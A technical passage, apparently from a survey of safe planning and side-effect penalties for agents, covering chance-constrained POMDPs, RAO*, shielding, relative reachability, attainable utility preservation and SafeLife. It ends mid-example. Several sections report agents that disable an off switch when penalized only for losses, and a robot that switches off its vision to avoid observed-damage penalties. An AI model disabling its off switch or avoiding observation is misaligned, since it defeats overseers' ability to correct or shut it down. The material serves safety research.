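An agent with partial observation needs the same formula, applied to beliefs. The violation probability r(b) is then the total probability of the forbidden states in the belief b, and the sum runs over the possible next observations. The second part of the formula covers only runs that have been safe so far, so the planner has to remove the forbidden states from b before it predicts what the agent will observe.

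Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO\**, derived the execution risk for POMDPs and presented a search algorithm, RAO\*, that uses it. The algorithm builds a graph of the beliefs the agent might come to hold:

1. It starts with the agent's initial belief.
2. For each action available at a belief, it adds one new belief for every observation that might follow.
3. It estimates the reward and the risk that lie beyond the beliefs it has not yet explored. Both estimates are optimistic, so the reward is never too low and the risk is never too high.
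4. It discards any choice that would exceed the risk limit even on these optimistic estimates.
5. It takes the best policy that remains, explores further along it, and repeats the process until that policy has no unexplored beliefs left.

The optimistic risk estimate can greatly reduce the amount of searching. If an action already carries a 5% risk and the limit is 1%, the algorithm does not need to examine what might follow. Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO\* on restoring a power supply after faults and on planning for autonomous science agents. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses RAO\* to choose manoeuvres for a car when it is uncertain what the surrounding vehicles will do.

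The savings depend on good estimates, which are hard to provide for an unfamiliar environment. *Vulcan* (2018) notes that in the worst case RAO\* has to recompute the best policy every time it adds a state, and may examine every possible policy.

RAO\* is fast because it leaves some states unexplored, but stopping it early is dangerous because it may miss the risk beyond those states. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with a risk limit of 2/3. If RAO\* stops before exploring one particular state, it may count the risk beyond that state as 0. It then selects a policy with an estimated risk of 1/4 and a true risk of 3/4. The agent in this example always knows which state it is in, so the error comes entirely from the unfinished search.

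Their own algorithm, RAMCP, instead starts with an upper bound of 1 on the risk and lowers it only as simulations find enough futures that meet the requirement. An agent that has to act before planning is complete needs this kind of bound, because an error then makes it too cautious rather than too bold. According to *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024), existing online methods still did not provide reliable and safe behaviour for planners that must be ready to stop at any time.

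RAO\* also considers only policies that never randomise, and Chatterjee and colleagues note that these may earn arbitrarily less reward than the best randomised policy. In a safety system, that loss may be worth accepting for behaviour that people can inspect. RAO\* also needs finite lists of states, actions and observations. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2022) extends chance constraints to continuous quantities such as position, using random samples to estimate the probabilities.

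### Policies that knowingly exceed their limit

Suppose that the disk agent earns 10 for freeing the space and pays 1 for every check, and that its execution risk may be at most 1%. It can choose among these policies:

| Policy | Expected reward | Execution risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10 | 5% |
| Check once and delete after "ok" | 7.65 | 1% |
| Check again after "ok" and delete after two | 5.85 | 0.2% |
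| Keep the file | 0 | 0% |

The planner rules out deleting at once and chooses the policy with one check, whereas a 1% limit on the belief at the moment of deletion required two checks. The results differ because execution risk is averaged over all runs, including the 13.5% in which the check rejects the backup and the agent takes no risk. In the runs where the agent does delete the file, the risk given its belief at that moment is 1.16%.

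Limits on expected cost can produce a larger gap. A constrained POMDP requires a policy's expected total cost, computed from the agent's initial belief, to stay below a limit. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must drive through one of two cave tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky. Driving over rocks damages the wheels, at a cost of 10, and the expected cost must stay below 5. The rover's sensor identifies the terrain correctly 80% of the time.

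If the sensor reports rocks, the rover's belief that tunnel A is rocky rises to 80%, and the expected cost of driving through rises to 8. A rover following the optimal policy drives through anyway. If the sensor reports no rocks, the expected cost is only 2. The two reports are equally likely, so the expected cost from the start is 5, exactly the limit. In half of all runs, the rover therefore drives through with an expected cost above the limit, even though it could have taken the other tunnel. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

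The policy is correct by the definition of a constrained POMDP, as they acknowledge. Like the randomised policies of constrained MDPs, it keeps the average over many runs within the limit, but individual runs can exceed it. Forbidding randomisation does not help, since the policy in this example is already deterministic.

The policy also fails if the rover replans on the way. After a report of rocks, a rover replanning with the same limit would choose tunnel B, abandoning the plan that had made tunnel A attractive. In a simplified version of the example, entering tunnel A and replanning earns less than choosing tunnel B from the start.

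Ho and colleagues' remedy is to apply the limit at every belief the agent may reach. The agent keeps a remaining budget d, which starts at the original limit. After each action a taken with belief b, the budget becomes

d′ = (d − C(b, a)) / γ,

where C(b, a) is the expected cost of the action and γ is the discount factor. The expected cost of the rest of the policy must never exceed the remaining budget. Without discounting, this is ordinary bookkeeping, like remembering that 0.6% of a 1% risk limit is already gone. Applied to the disk agent with a cost of 1 per lost file, the rule forbids deletion after a single "ok", because the expected cost of 1.16% is above the budget of 1%.

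With this rule, at least one best policy never randomises, and planning again does not change the limit. The rule does reduce the reward, from 12 to 10 for the best policy in the simplified cave example. In their experiments, Ho and colleagues found that self-destructive behaviour was common in constrained POMDPs, and that their own policies avoided it while earning competitive rewards. They did not require the actual cost to always stay within the limit, because an agent that is always somewhat unsure of the state could then do very little.

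### Shields for a set of possible states

A designer who wants no risk can ignore how probable each state is and consider only which states are possible. A belief's support is the set of states to which it assigns a probability above zero. If the disk agent is 99% sure that its copy is good, the support still includes both the state where the copy is good and the state where it failed.

Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2021) developed a way to compute which supports are safe to be in, and Carr and colleagues (2023) used these safe supports to shield agents that learn by trial and error. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, adapted this shielding to agents that plan while they act. A support is winning if some policy starting from it reaches a goal state with probability 1 and an unsafe state with probability 0. The shield allows an action only if every support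 the action may lead to is winning.

In one example, a robot moves around a grid on slippery ground. Each move takes it one square with probability 0.8 and two squares with probability 0.2. The robot believes it is in the second or third square of the top row, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. Moving east could take it to the third, fourth or fifth square, so the shield blocks the move. An unshielded planner drove the robot into this obstacle. The reward for reaching the flag was 1,000, and the penalty for a collision was only 5.

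For this kind of shield, a check that sometimes misses a failure is much worse than one that sometimes raises a false alarm. The disk agent's check passes 20% of failed backups, so a failed copy remains possible after any number of "ok" results, and the shield never allows the deletion. If the check never passed a failed backup, one "ok" would be enough, even if the check also rejected 10% of good ones. The designer of a shielded agent's sensor should therefore accept many false alarms to rule out false all-clears.

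Sheng and colleagues combined their shields with POMCP, a planner that represents its belief as a collection of possible states, called particles. Before each real action, POMCP simulates many possible futures from these particles (40,000 in their experiments). In the simpler of two versions, the shield blocks only unsafe next actions, so the planner may still judge the remaining actions by simulated futures that break the rules later. In the other version, the shield checks every step of every simulated future.

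Computing the shield for a whole problem took more than an hour in three of the nine problems they tried, and they stopped those computations at the one-hour mark. To handle larger problems, they therefore divided each one into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and worked backwards from the part that contained the goal. This method can rule out some safe actions. In one grid, the only safe way forward from a square led back through the previous room, and the room-by-room method did not find it.

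The table compares the unshielded planner with the two versions of the divided shield. Returns are averages over ten runs, and higher is better.

| Problem | States | Unsafe visits without a shield | Return without a shield | Return, next action checked | Return, every simulated step checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 82 | 1.9 | 974.0 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Driving with limited fuel | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199.0 | −248.4 | 933.6 |
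| Collecting rocks, smaller | about 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013.3 | 406.6 | 1,091.5 |
| Collecting rocks, larger | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008.0 | −119.0 | 540.4 |

Each rock was either valuable or dangerous, and the robot had to get close to be certain which. With either version of the shield, the robot never entered an unsafe state, but in the largest problem, avoiding all danger roughly halved the return. With limited fuel, the shielded robot did far better than the unshielded one if the shield checked every simulated step.

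Ten clean runs are weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails in a quarter of its runs would still have a 6% chance of ten clean ones. The guarantee has to come from the proof, which assumes that the planner knows every state the agent may be in. Sheng and colleagues warn that a collection of particles may omit some of these states. If the planner draws 10,000 particles independently, it has a 37% chance of missing a state whose probability is 0.01%. A shield is supposed to deal with such unlikely states, so the designer has to use enough particles or track the support separately.

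*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to robots that share their space with moving agents, such as pedestrians. The planner predicts where each pedestrian will be at each of the next few steps and surrounds every prediction with a region of possible error. It adjusts the size of these regions based on its recent prediction errors, and computes a new shield that keeps the robot out of them. The robot no longer needs an exact model of the pedestrians, but the method can no longer guarantee zero risk, because a pedestrian may step outside the predicted region.

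### Which questions an algorithm can answer

It is easier to compute whether an agent can avoid all risk than whether it can keep the risk to 1%. Whether an action might lead to an unsafe state depends only on which states the agent might be in. This set of possible states is called a support, and a POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 of them. An algorithm can in principle go through every support and remove those from which the agent cannot stay safe and reach its goal. An algorithm can therefore always determine whether the agent can reach its goal with probability 1 and cause harm with probability 0, which means the problem is decidable. But a grid problem with 37 states has up to 137 billion supports, so practical methods avoid listing them all when they search for those from which the agent can safely reach its goal.

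With a limit such as 1%, the exact belief matters, and the agent may come to hold infinitely many different beliefs. Wang studied policies that reach a goal with a probability above one threshold while keeping the probability of visiting unsafe states below another. Earlier researchers had shown that finding such policies is undecidable in general if the number of steps is unlimited. This means that no algorithm can solve every such problem, though one may still solve many of them.

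Wang avoided the difficulty by fixing the number of steps in advance. The agent can then have only finitely many histories of actions and observations, each leading to one belief. But an agent with two actions and two possible observations has about a trillion histories after 20 steps. Settling for a good policy instead of the best one does not remove the problem. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* cites a proof that, when the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best reward unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

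Chatterjee and colleagues show that when rewards are discounted, a planner can ignore everything after a certain step if it accepts a small error, because later rewards eventually become negligible. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards between 0 and 1, and an allowed error of 0.1, their formula gives 117 steps. The same cutoff does not work for a limit on the probability of ever doing harm, because losing a file at step 500 is as bad as losing it at step 1. A plan that ignores everything after step 117 offers no protection against later harm.

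A designer therefore has to either demand certainty or allow some risk over a fixed period. An algorithm can verify certainty, but an agent with noisy sensors may be unable to achieve it. Chance constraints and RAO\* allow some risk. An agent that runs for years eventually has to renew its risk limit, and the permitted risks then add up again.

### When the agent's model is wrong

An agent's beliefs can only be as accurate as its model. Suppose the check passes 40% of failed backups, but the agent assumes 20%. After two "ok" results, the agent calculates a risk of 0.26% when the true risk is 1.03%, so it breaks its 1% limit without knowing it. If the check works as the agent assumes but the backup command fails 20% of the time instead of 5%, the true risk is 1.22%.

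A shield does not depend on these probabilities, but it can still fail if its designer leaves out a possibility. For example, if the designer wrongly assumes that a failed backup can never pass the check, the shield allows the deletion after one "ok", and the agent loses the file in 1% of runs.

Partial observation makes it harder for an agent to notice possibilities missing from its model. An agent that sees its state can tell when something has happened that its model did not include, but an agent that works with beliefs may get an observation that is also consistent with something its model does include. Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief in a state by the probability of the observation in that state, so a state that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. The disk agent in the last example would remain certain that the copy was good even if ten later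 checks rejected it, unless its model included another way for the copy to be bad.

Designers can reduce the problem by treating uncertain features of the model as hidden parts of the state. Suppose that the agent does not know whether failures are random or whether 5% of tape drives are broken and fail every time. If the check rejects one backup, the probability that it failed is 29.6% in either case. The agent then makes a new backup, and the check rejects that too. If failures are random, the chance that the new backup failed is again 29.6%. If the fault lies in the drive, it is

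(0.05 × 0.8²) / (0.05 × 0.8² + 0.95 × 0.1²) ≈ 77%.

An agent that includes the state of the drive in its belief would soon stop retrying and ask for a new drive. This works only for faults the designer thought of, and every added feature enlarges a planning problem that is already hard to solve.

### Does a penalty reward the agent for not looking?

A designer may prefer to penalize damage rather than limit risk. When the agent cannot see everything, it matters whether the penalty depends on the damage the agent observes or the damage it believes it has done.

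Suppose the agent has deleted a file without checking its backup, so there is a 5% chance that the file is lost. The designer subtracts 100 from the agent's reward if the agent observes that a file is lost. If the agent inspects the backup tape with a perfect test, its expected penalty is 0.05 × 100 = 5. If it never looks, its penalty is 0. The agent therefore does best by not looking, even if the inspection is free, and it would give up to 5 units of reward to avoid an inspection. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot with the same incentive, which switches off its vision so that it sees no mess.

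Now suppose that the penalty is 100 times the believed probability that the file is lost. An agent that does not look has a belief of 5% and pays 5. An agent that looks pays 100 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, which also comes to 5 on average. The noisy check gives the same result:

0.865 × 1.16% + 0.135 × 29.6% ≈ 5%.

This holds for any observation. If D is the event that there was damage and o is what the agent observes, then

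Σ P(o) P(D | o) = Σ P(D and o) = P(D),

where the sums run over all possible observations. Good news and bad news balance exactly, so the expected belief after looking equals the belief before. The agent can't lower its expected penalty by covering a camera or by inspecting only the places where it expects to find nothing wrong.

Checking becomes worthwhile once the agent can act on the result. Suppose the deleted file stays in a recycle bin for a day and restoring it carries a penalty of 10. Without a check, the agent leaves the file there, because the expected penalty of 5 is lower than the penalty for restoring it. With a check, the agent restores the file only after a rejection, which reduces the expected penalty to 0.865 × 1.16 + 0.135 × 10 ≈ 2.35. The agent should therefore accept a penalty of up to about 2.65 for the check.

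The costs in a constrained POMDP already work this way. Ho and colleagues define the cost of an action as its average over the states the agent may be in, whether or not the agent ever finds out which state it was in. The wrong incentive arises when a designer computes the penalty from the agent's own reports or sensor readings, as may easily happen with an agent that learns from recorded outcomes. *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs with and Without Cost Observations* (Hou, 2016) treats observed and unobserved costs separately for agents that try to keep their total cost below a threshold, and shows that the difference affects the results.

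The balance depends on three conditions: the agent must update its beliefs correctly, checking must not itself cause or prevent damage, and the penalty must be proportional to the believed probability of damage. A penalty with a threshold violates the last condition. Suppose the agent receives a fixed penalty whenever its belief that the file is lost exceeds 10%. If its current belief is 5%, it receives no penalty without checking, but checking would trigger the penalty 13.5% of the time, so it has a reason not to check. If the threshold is 2% instead, the agent is certain to be penalized unless it checks, so it will check even when it cannot act on the result.

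A designer could also reward knowledge directly. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) mentions a variant of the POMDP in which the reward depends on the agent's belief, which lets designers model tasks meant to gather information. But a reward for certainty does not depend on how the agent becomes certain. The disk agent could earn it by testing the tape carefully, or by erasing the tape, because it would then know that there was no copy.

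## How can an agent tell its own side effects from changes that would have happened anyway?

The penalties for lost files in the last examples were based on the assumption that the agent had lost them. On a shared disk, other people lose files too. Suppose the disk holds 100 papers when the disk agent starts work and 97 when it finishes, because the agent deleted one without a backup and a colleague deleted two. If the agent compares the first state with the last, it counts three lost papers, but it would have counted two even if it had done nothing.

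An agent can identify its side effects by comparing what is on the disk with the 98 papers that would be there if it had not acted. No sensor can observe that hypothetical disk, so the agent has to estimate its contents from a model of how the world changes when it does not act.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into two parts. The baseline is the state with which the agent compares the actual one, and the deviation measure expresses how far apart the two are. At each step, the agent receives

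r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the reward for the task, sₜ₊₁ is the state after the action, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Unlike a ban, a penalty can allow a cook to break eggs for an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking a vase is larger than the gain from taking a shortcut through it, but the penalty for breaking eggs is smaller than the gain from making the omelette.

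### Three choices of baseline

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint was an early version of this idea. This baseline works well if nothing but the agent changes the environment.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world, modelled on a sushi restaurant, to show what goes wrong when an agent doesn't make this distinction. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats it at the end of the belt. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, and knocking the sushi off the belt on the way makes the trip no faster or slower. Nobody can bring the sushi back once the customer has eaten it, so an agent with a starting-state baseline is penalized for a change it did not cause. It avoids the penalty by knocking the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it, a behaviour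 called interference. On the shared disk, the same agent would have a reason to stop its colleague from deleting his own drafts.

With an inaction baseline, the agent compares the current state with the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

A second grid world shows a different fault in the inaction baseline. A conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent is then penalized at every step that the vase stays intact. If the penalty is 1 per step and 15 steps remain, the agent can avoid most of the 15 by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, and it still keeps the 50. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Similarly,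 an agent managing a disk could earn a reward for saving a thesis from an automatic clean-up and then delete the thesis.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The agent compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing on the last step only. When it takes the vase off the belt, it receives a penalty once, at the moment it earns the reward. One step later, doing nothing would leave the vase on the floor, so the baseline also contains an intact vase and the agent has no difference to undo.

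### Why the agent has to simulate two futures

Comparing only the two states misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent moves a vase from a safe place onto the belt. One step later the vase is still intact, as it would be if the agent had done nothing. By the time it breaks, the vase is already on the belt in the baseline too, and doing nothing for one step cannot save it, so the agent receives no penalty for the damage.

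The remedy is to simulate inaction from both the actual state and the baseline state. The vase breaks in the simulation that starts from the actual state, where it is on the belt, but not in the one that starts from the baseline state, where it is on the floor. The first simulation alone would show that the vase will break, but not whether it would have broken anyway.

Turner and colleagues compared the two simulated futures at a single later step, which misses any damage that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead averaged over all later steps, giving each one less weight than the one before:

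RV(sₜ) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ V(state after k further steps of inaction from sₜ),

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2, and so on, and V is the value of a state. Let V be 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it has broken. If the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, RV is 1 − γ² for the actual state and 1 for the baseline, so the agent pays for a difference of γ². With γ = 0.99, this is 0.98, almost as much as for breaking the vase at once. But the agent pays only 0.05 for damage that happens 300 steps later, so the average still makes it cheap to cause harm in the distant future.

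### Measuring how far the world has moved

The most direct deviation measure is how hard it would be to get to the baseline state from the actual one. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣ^N(x; y)],

where N(x; y) is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over all policies. The unreachability measure is then

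d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ).

If γᵣ is 1, R is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y, and the agent receives no penalty for changes it is certain it can undo. With γᵣ = 0.99, a change that takes three steps to undo carries a penalty of about 0.03. The measure resembles the return requirement that Moldovan and Abbeel placed on their exploring rover.

The flaw in this penalty is that it cannot rise above 1. An agent that cannot get back to the baseline receives a penalty of 1 whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. In the box environment, for example, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where it stays movable. Both choices are strictly irreversible, because even if the agent pushes the box back from the right, it ends up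 on the other side of the box. Since the penalty is 1 either way, the agent takes the shorter path and leaves the box stuck in the corner.

Relative reachability solves this by considering every state s, not only the baseline:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over all of them. The penalty is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach states, compared with the baseline. Once the box is in a corner, the agent can't reach any state where the box is elsewhere, so the penalty is larger for pushing it into the corner than for pushing it to the right.

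The paper gives the example of a world with two vases, which has four possible states. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of the four states (both vases intact, and only the other vase broken), so the penalty is 1/2 when γᵣ = 1. Breaking both vases leaves only one reachable state and raises the penalty to 3/4.

The penalty thus grows with the damage, but very unevenly in a larger room. Each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the penalty for k broken vases is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty and the eleventh adds less than 0.0005. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value being able to reach them, which would change these proportions, but they tested only equal weights.

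Turner and colleagues' attainable utility measure uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, 𝓡, instead of states:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|𝓡|) Σ |Vᵣ(s′ₜ) − Vᵣ(sₜ)|.

Vᵣ(s) is the highest total of reward r that the agent could still get from state s, with later rewards discounted. If the set contained one reward function for each vase, giving reward while that vase was intact, every broken vase would add the same amount to the penalty. The penalty therefore depends on which reward functions the designer puts in the set.

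### What happened in the grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure. Their agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes and had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. For each combination, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best performance score, which was hidden from the agent.

| Baseline | Measure | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the rescued vase | Keeps the box out of the corner |
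|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Yes | Only without discounting | No |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Yes | Only without discounting, and if only losses count | Yes |
| Inaction | Attainable utility | Yes | At best some of the time | Yes |
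| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent with a starting-state baseline and the unreachability measure gets a good result by accident. It leaves the sushi alone only because it can never return to the starting state, so it receives the maximum penalty whatever it does and the penalty has no influence on its behaviour.

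Reversibility better explains the exception in the vase test. If γᵣ is 1 and only losses count, the penalty ignores reversible changes. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent receives no penalty for the rescue and has nothing to offset. A designer who also wants to discourage reversible changes needs the stepwise baseline.

An agent with no penalty already scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test. In those two worlds, the agent behaved worse with a badly designed penalty than with none. Each world tests for one known fault, and the researchers tuned β using a score that a designer would not have in a new environment. They present the results as a proof of concept and do not claim to have found every bad incentive.

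### Should the agent pay for gains as well as losses?

Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility also counts gains. Turner and colleagues count gains because people must be able to correct the agent, even though people rarely object when an agent becomes better able to help them. Suppose an agent predicts that somebody will switch it off unless it acts. In the baseline, it is off and can achieve almost nothing. If it disables the switch, its abilities are greater than in the baseline, so an agent penalized only for losses incurs no penalty for doing this.

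Krakovna and colleagues tested this with an off switch that the agent could disable before reaching its goal. Under the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses in reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents penalized for gains as well as losses did not. But penalizing gains also makes an agent more reluctant to improve anything. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative changes, so by Turner and colleagues' argument, its agents would need some other safeguard against disabling an off switch.

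### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues call their complete method attainable utility preservation (AUP). They view reward design as a repeated process in which designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does and correct their mistakes. A correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed the equipment that the corrected task requires. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal, even before anyone has written that goal down.

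Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected total of auxiliary reward i if the agent takes action a in state s and then does as well as it can. With ∅ for the no-op action, the penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. Doing nothing always costs exactly zero, because the two Q terms are then the same.

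The auxiliary rewards can be random. In one grid world, five such reward functions were enough to stop an agent from getting a crate stuck in a corner. Turner and colleagues infer that the best achievable values of most reward functions rise and fall together, as when damage to a machine hinders every goal that involves it. A designer could also choose auxiliary rewards that represent other people's goals.

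The method was tested in five worlds, where the agent had to avoid wedging a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, breaking a vase it had rescued from a belt, and blocking a pallet that was moving towards a person. An agent that planned nine steps ahead with the full method passed all five tests, but changing one part of the method at a time led to failures. With a starting-state baseline, the agent blocked the pallet and disabled the switch. With an inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt. When it was penalized only for losses, it disabled the switch.

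A simpler version learned the Q values directly, without simulating inaction, and it also disabled the switch. At the first step, the agent compares disabling the switch with doing nothing. But Qᵢ(s, ∅) assumes that the agent will act optimally from the next step on, which for most auxiliary rewards includes disabling the switch then. For an auxiliary reward that pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, the two options therefore differ by only 1. If the agent instead compared disabling the switch with being switched off, the difference would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the paper's γ of 0.996.

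The weight λ must also be chosen carefully. In these worlds, the episode ended when the agent reached the goal, and the agent could earn no auxiliary reward after that. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the scale, so an agent with a task reward of 1 received 1 − λ. With λ above 1, it never finished its task. Turner and colleagues used 0.67 and suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful.

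AUP also needs less computation than relative reachability, which requires a value for every pair of states. For the disk with 20 fluents, that is about 1.1 trillion pairs. AUP needs one Q function for each auxiliary reward.

### SafeLife

Grid worlds with a few dozen states cannot show whether a penalty works where damage spreads. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) provides a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, so a single disturbance can spread through a whole pattern. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones, then leaves through an exit. Nearby green patterns don't affect its score, but the benchmark measures how much the agent has disturbed them. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new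 yellow cells at random.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a starting-state penalty, which penalized them for every cell that differed from its initial value. In levels with spawners, the agents received large penalties soon after each episode began, whatever they did, and the random variation in these penalties obscured the reward for the task. In regions that were empty except for spawners, the agents preferred to destroy the spawners rather than let them create new cells. This is the same interference as in the sushi restaurant, but nobody had designed this environment to provoke it.

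*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. Random reward functions over billions of states would be too hard to learn, so the researchers used a single auxiliary reward. They first recorded the agent's observations as it wandered at random for 100,000 steps. They then trained a neural network to compress each observation into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. This reward contained no information about green cells being valuable.

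The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm and had no penalty.

| Task | Spawners | AUP's task reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easier levels | No | Higher | 28% of the unpenalized agent's |
| Build patterns, more green cells | No | Lower | 63% |
| Remove patterns | No | About equal | About 75% |
| Build patterns near spawners | Yes | 111% of the unpenalized agent's | 39% |

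They also tested a starting-state penalty like Wainwright and Eckersley's. In two of the three tasks without spawners, agents with this penalty disturbed fewer green cells than AUP agents did, but earned less reward. Near spawners, they wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

AUP gives agents more freedom to move things than a penalty on every changed cell, because it only lightly penalizes changes that the agent can easily undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any reward between 0 and 1. With k = 2 and SafeLife's γ of 0.97, this limit is 1.97, whereas an irreversible change could make a difference of up to 33. The agent can therefore push a crate out of the way and put it back later with only a small penalty.

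These results are the best evidence that an impact penalty can work outside toy problems, but the agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase when agents trained on a larger variety of levels, though the AUP agent still caused fewer than the unpenalized agent in every setting. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, the opposite of the pattern in the small grid worlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

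### Leaving the world fit for the next task

Explanations of why random auxiliary rewards work are partly guesswork. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) sought a principle from which to derive a penalty. They suggest that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. If the agent breaks a vase while carrying a box, it can't later put flowers in the vase.

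Their agent earns an extra reward for being able to complete an unknown future task. Each possible task i is to reach one goal state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. Task i is worth γ^Nᵢ, where Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal, and the extra reward is proportional to the average of these values over all tasks.

In a changing world, the extra reward for future tasks gives the agent a reason to interfere. A future task may involve the sushi, so the agent does better if the customer never eats it. Krakovna and colleagues define this incentive by removing the reward for the current task, leaving only the extra reward. If the agent could then do better than the baseline policy, which here means doing nothing, the extra reward gives it an incentive to interfere.

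"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" removes the agent's incentive to prevent changes that would have happened anyway by adding an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start of the episode. When a future task begins, both agents head for its goal, and the real agent gets a reward only once both have arrived. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the reward is γ^max(n, n′), where γ is the discount factor. The real agent therefore gains nothing by keeping a task possible that would have become impossible if it had done nothing.

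This removes the incentive because no policy can earn more of the extra reward than doing nothing. For every task, max(n, n′) is at least n′, so γ^max(n, n′) is at most γ^n′. An agent that does nothing is always in the same state as the reference agent, so n equals n′ and it receives exactly γ^n′. This proof assumes a deterministic environment, in which two agents that both do nothing always end up in the same state.

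The researchers measured the average number of unwanted effects per episode. They compared the method with a common alternative, which rewards the agent for remaining able to return to its starting state. The last two columns cover puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can trap boxes on the way.

| Extra reward | Sushi: interference | Vase on the shortest path | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
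|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Same, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can't return to the starting state. An agent rewarded only for being able to return therefore has no reason to avoid trapping boxes. The exact version of the future-task method avoided every unwanted effect but ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. The neural network could handle that puzzle, but its agent still trapped about one box per episode.

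### A vase that may break by itself

Chance causes trouble for every method that compares the actual world with a simulated one. Suppose that a vase breaks by itself with probability 0.2, and that the agent does nothing. To compute the inaction baseline, it simulates the same situation with a fresh set of random events. The real vase breaks while the simulated one survives with probability

0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

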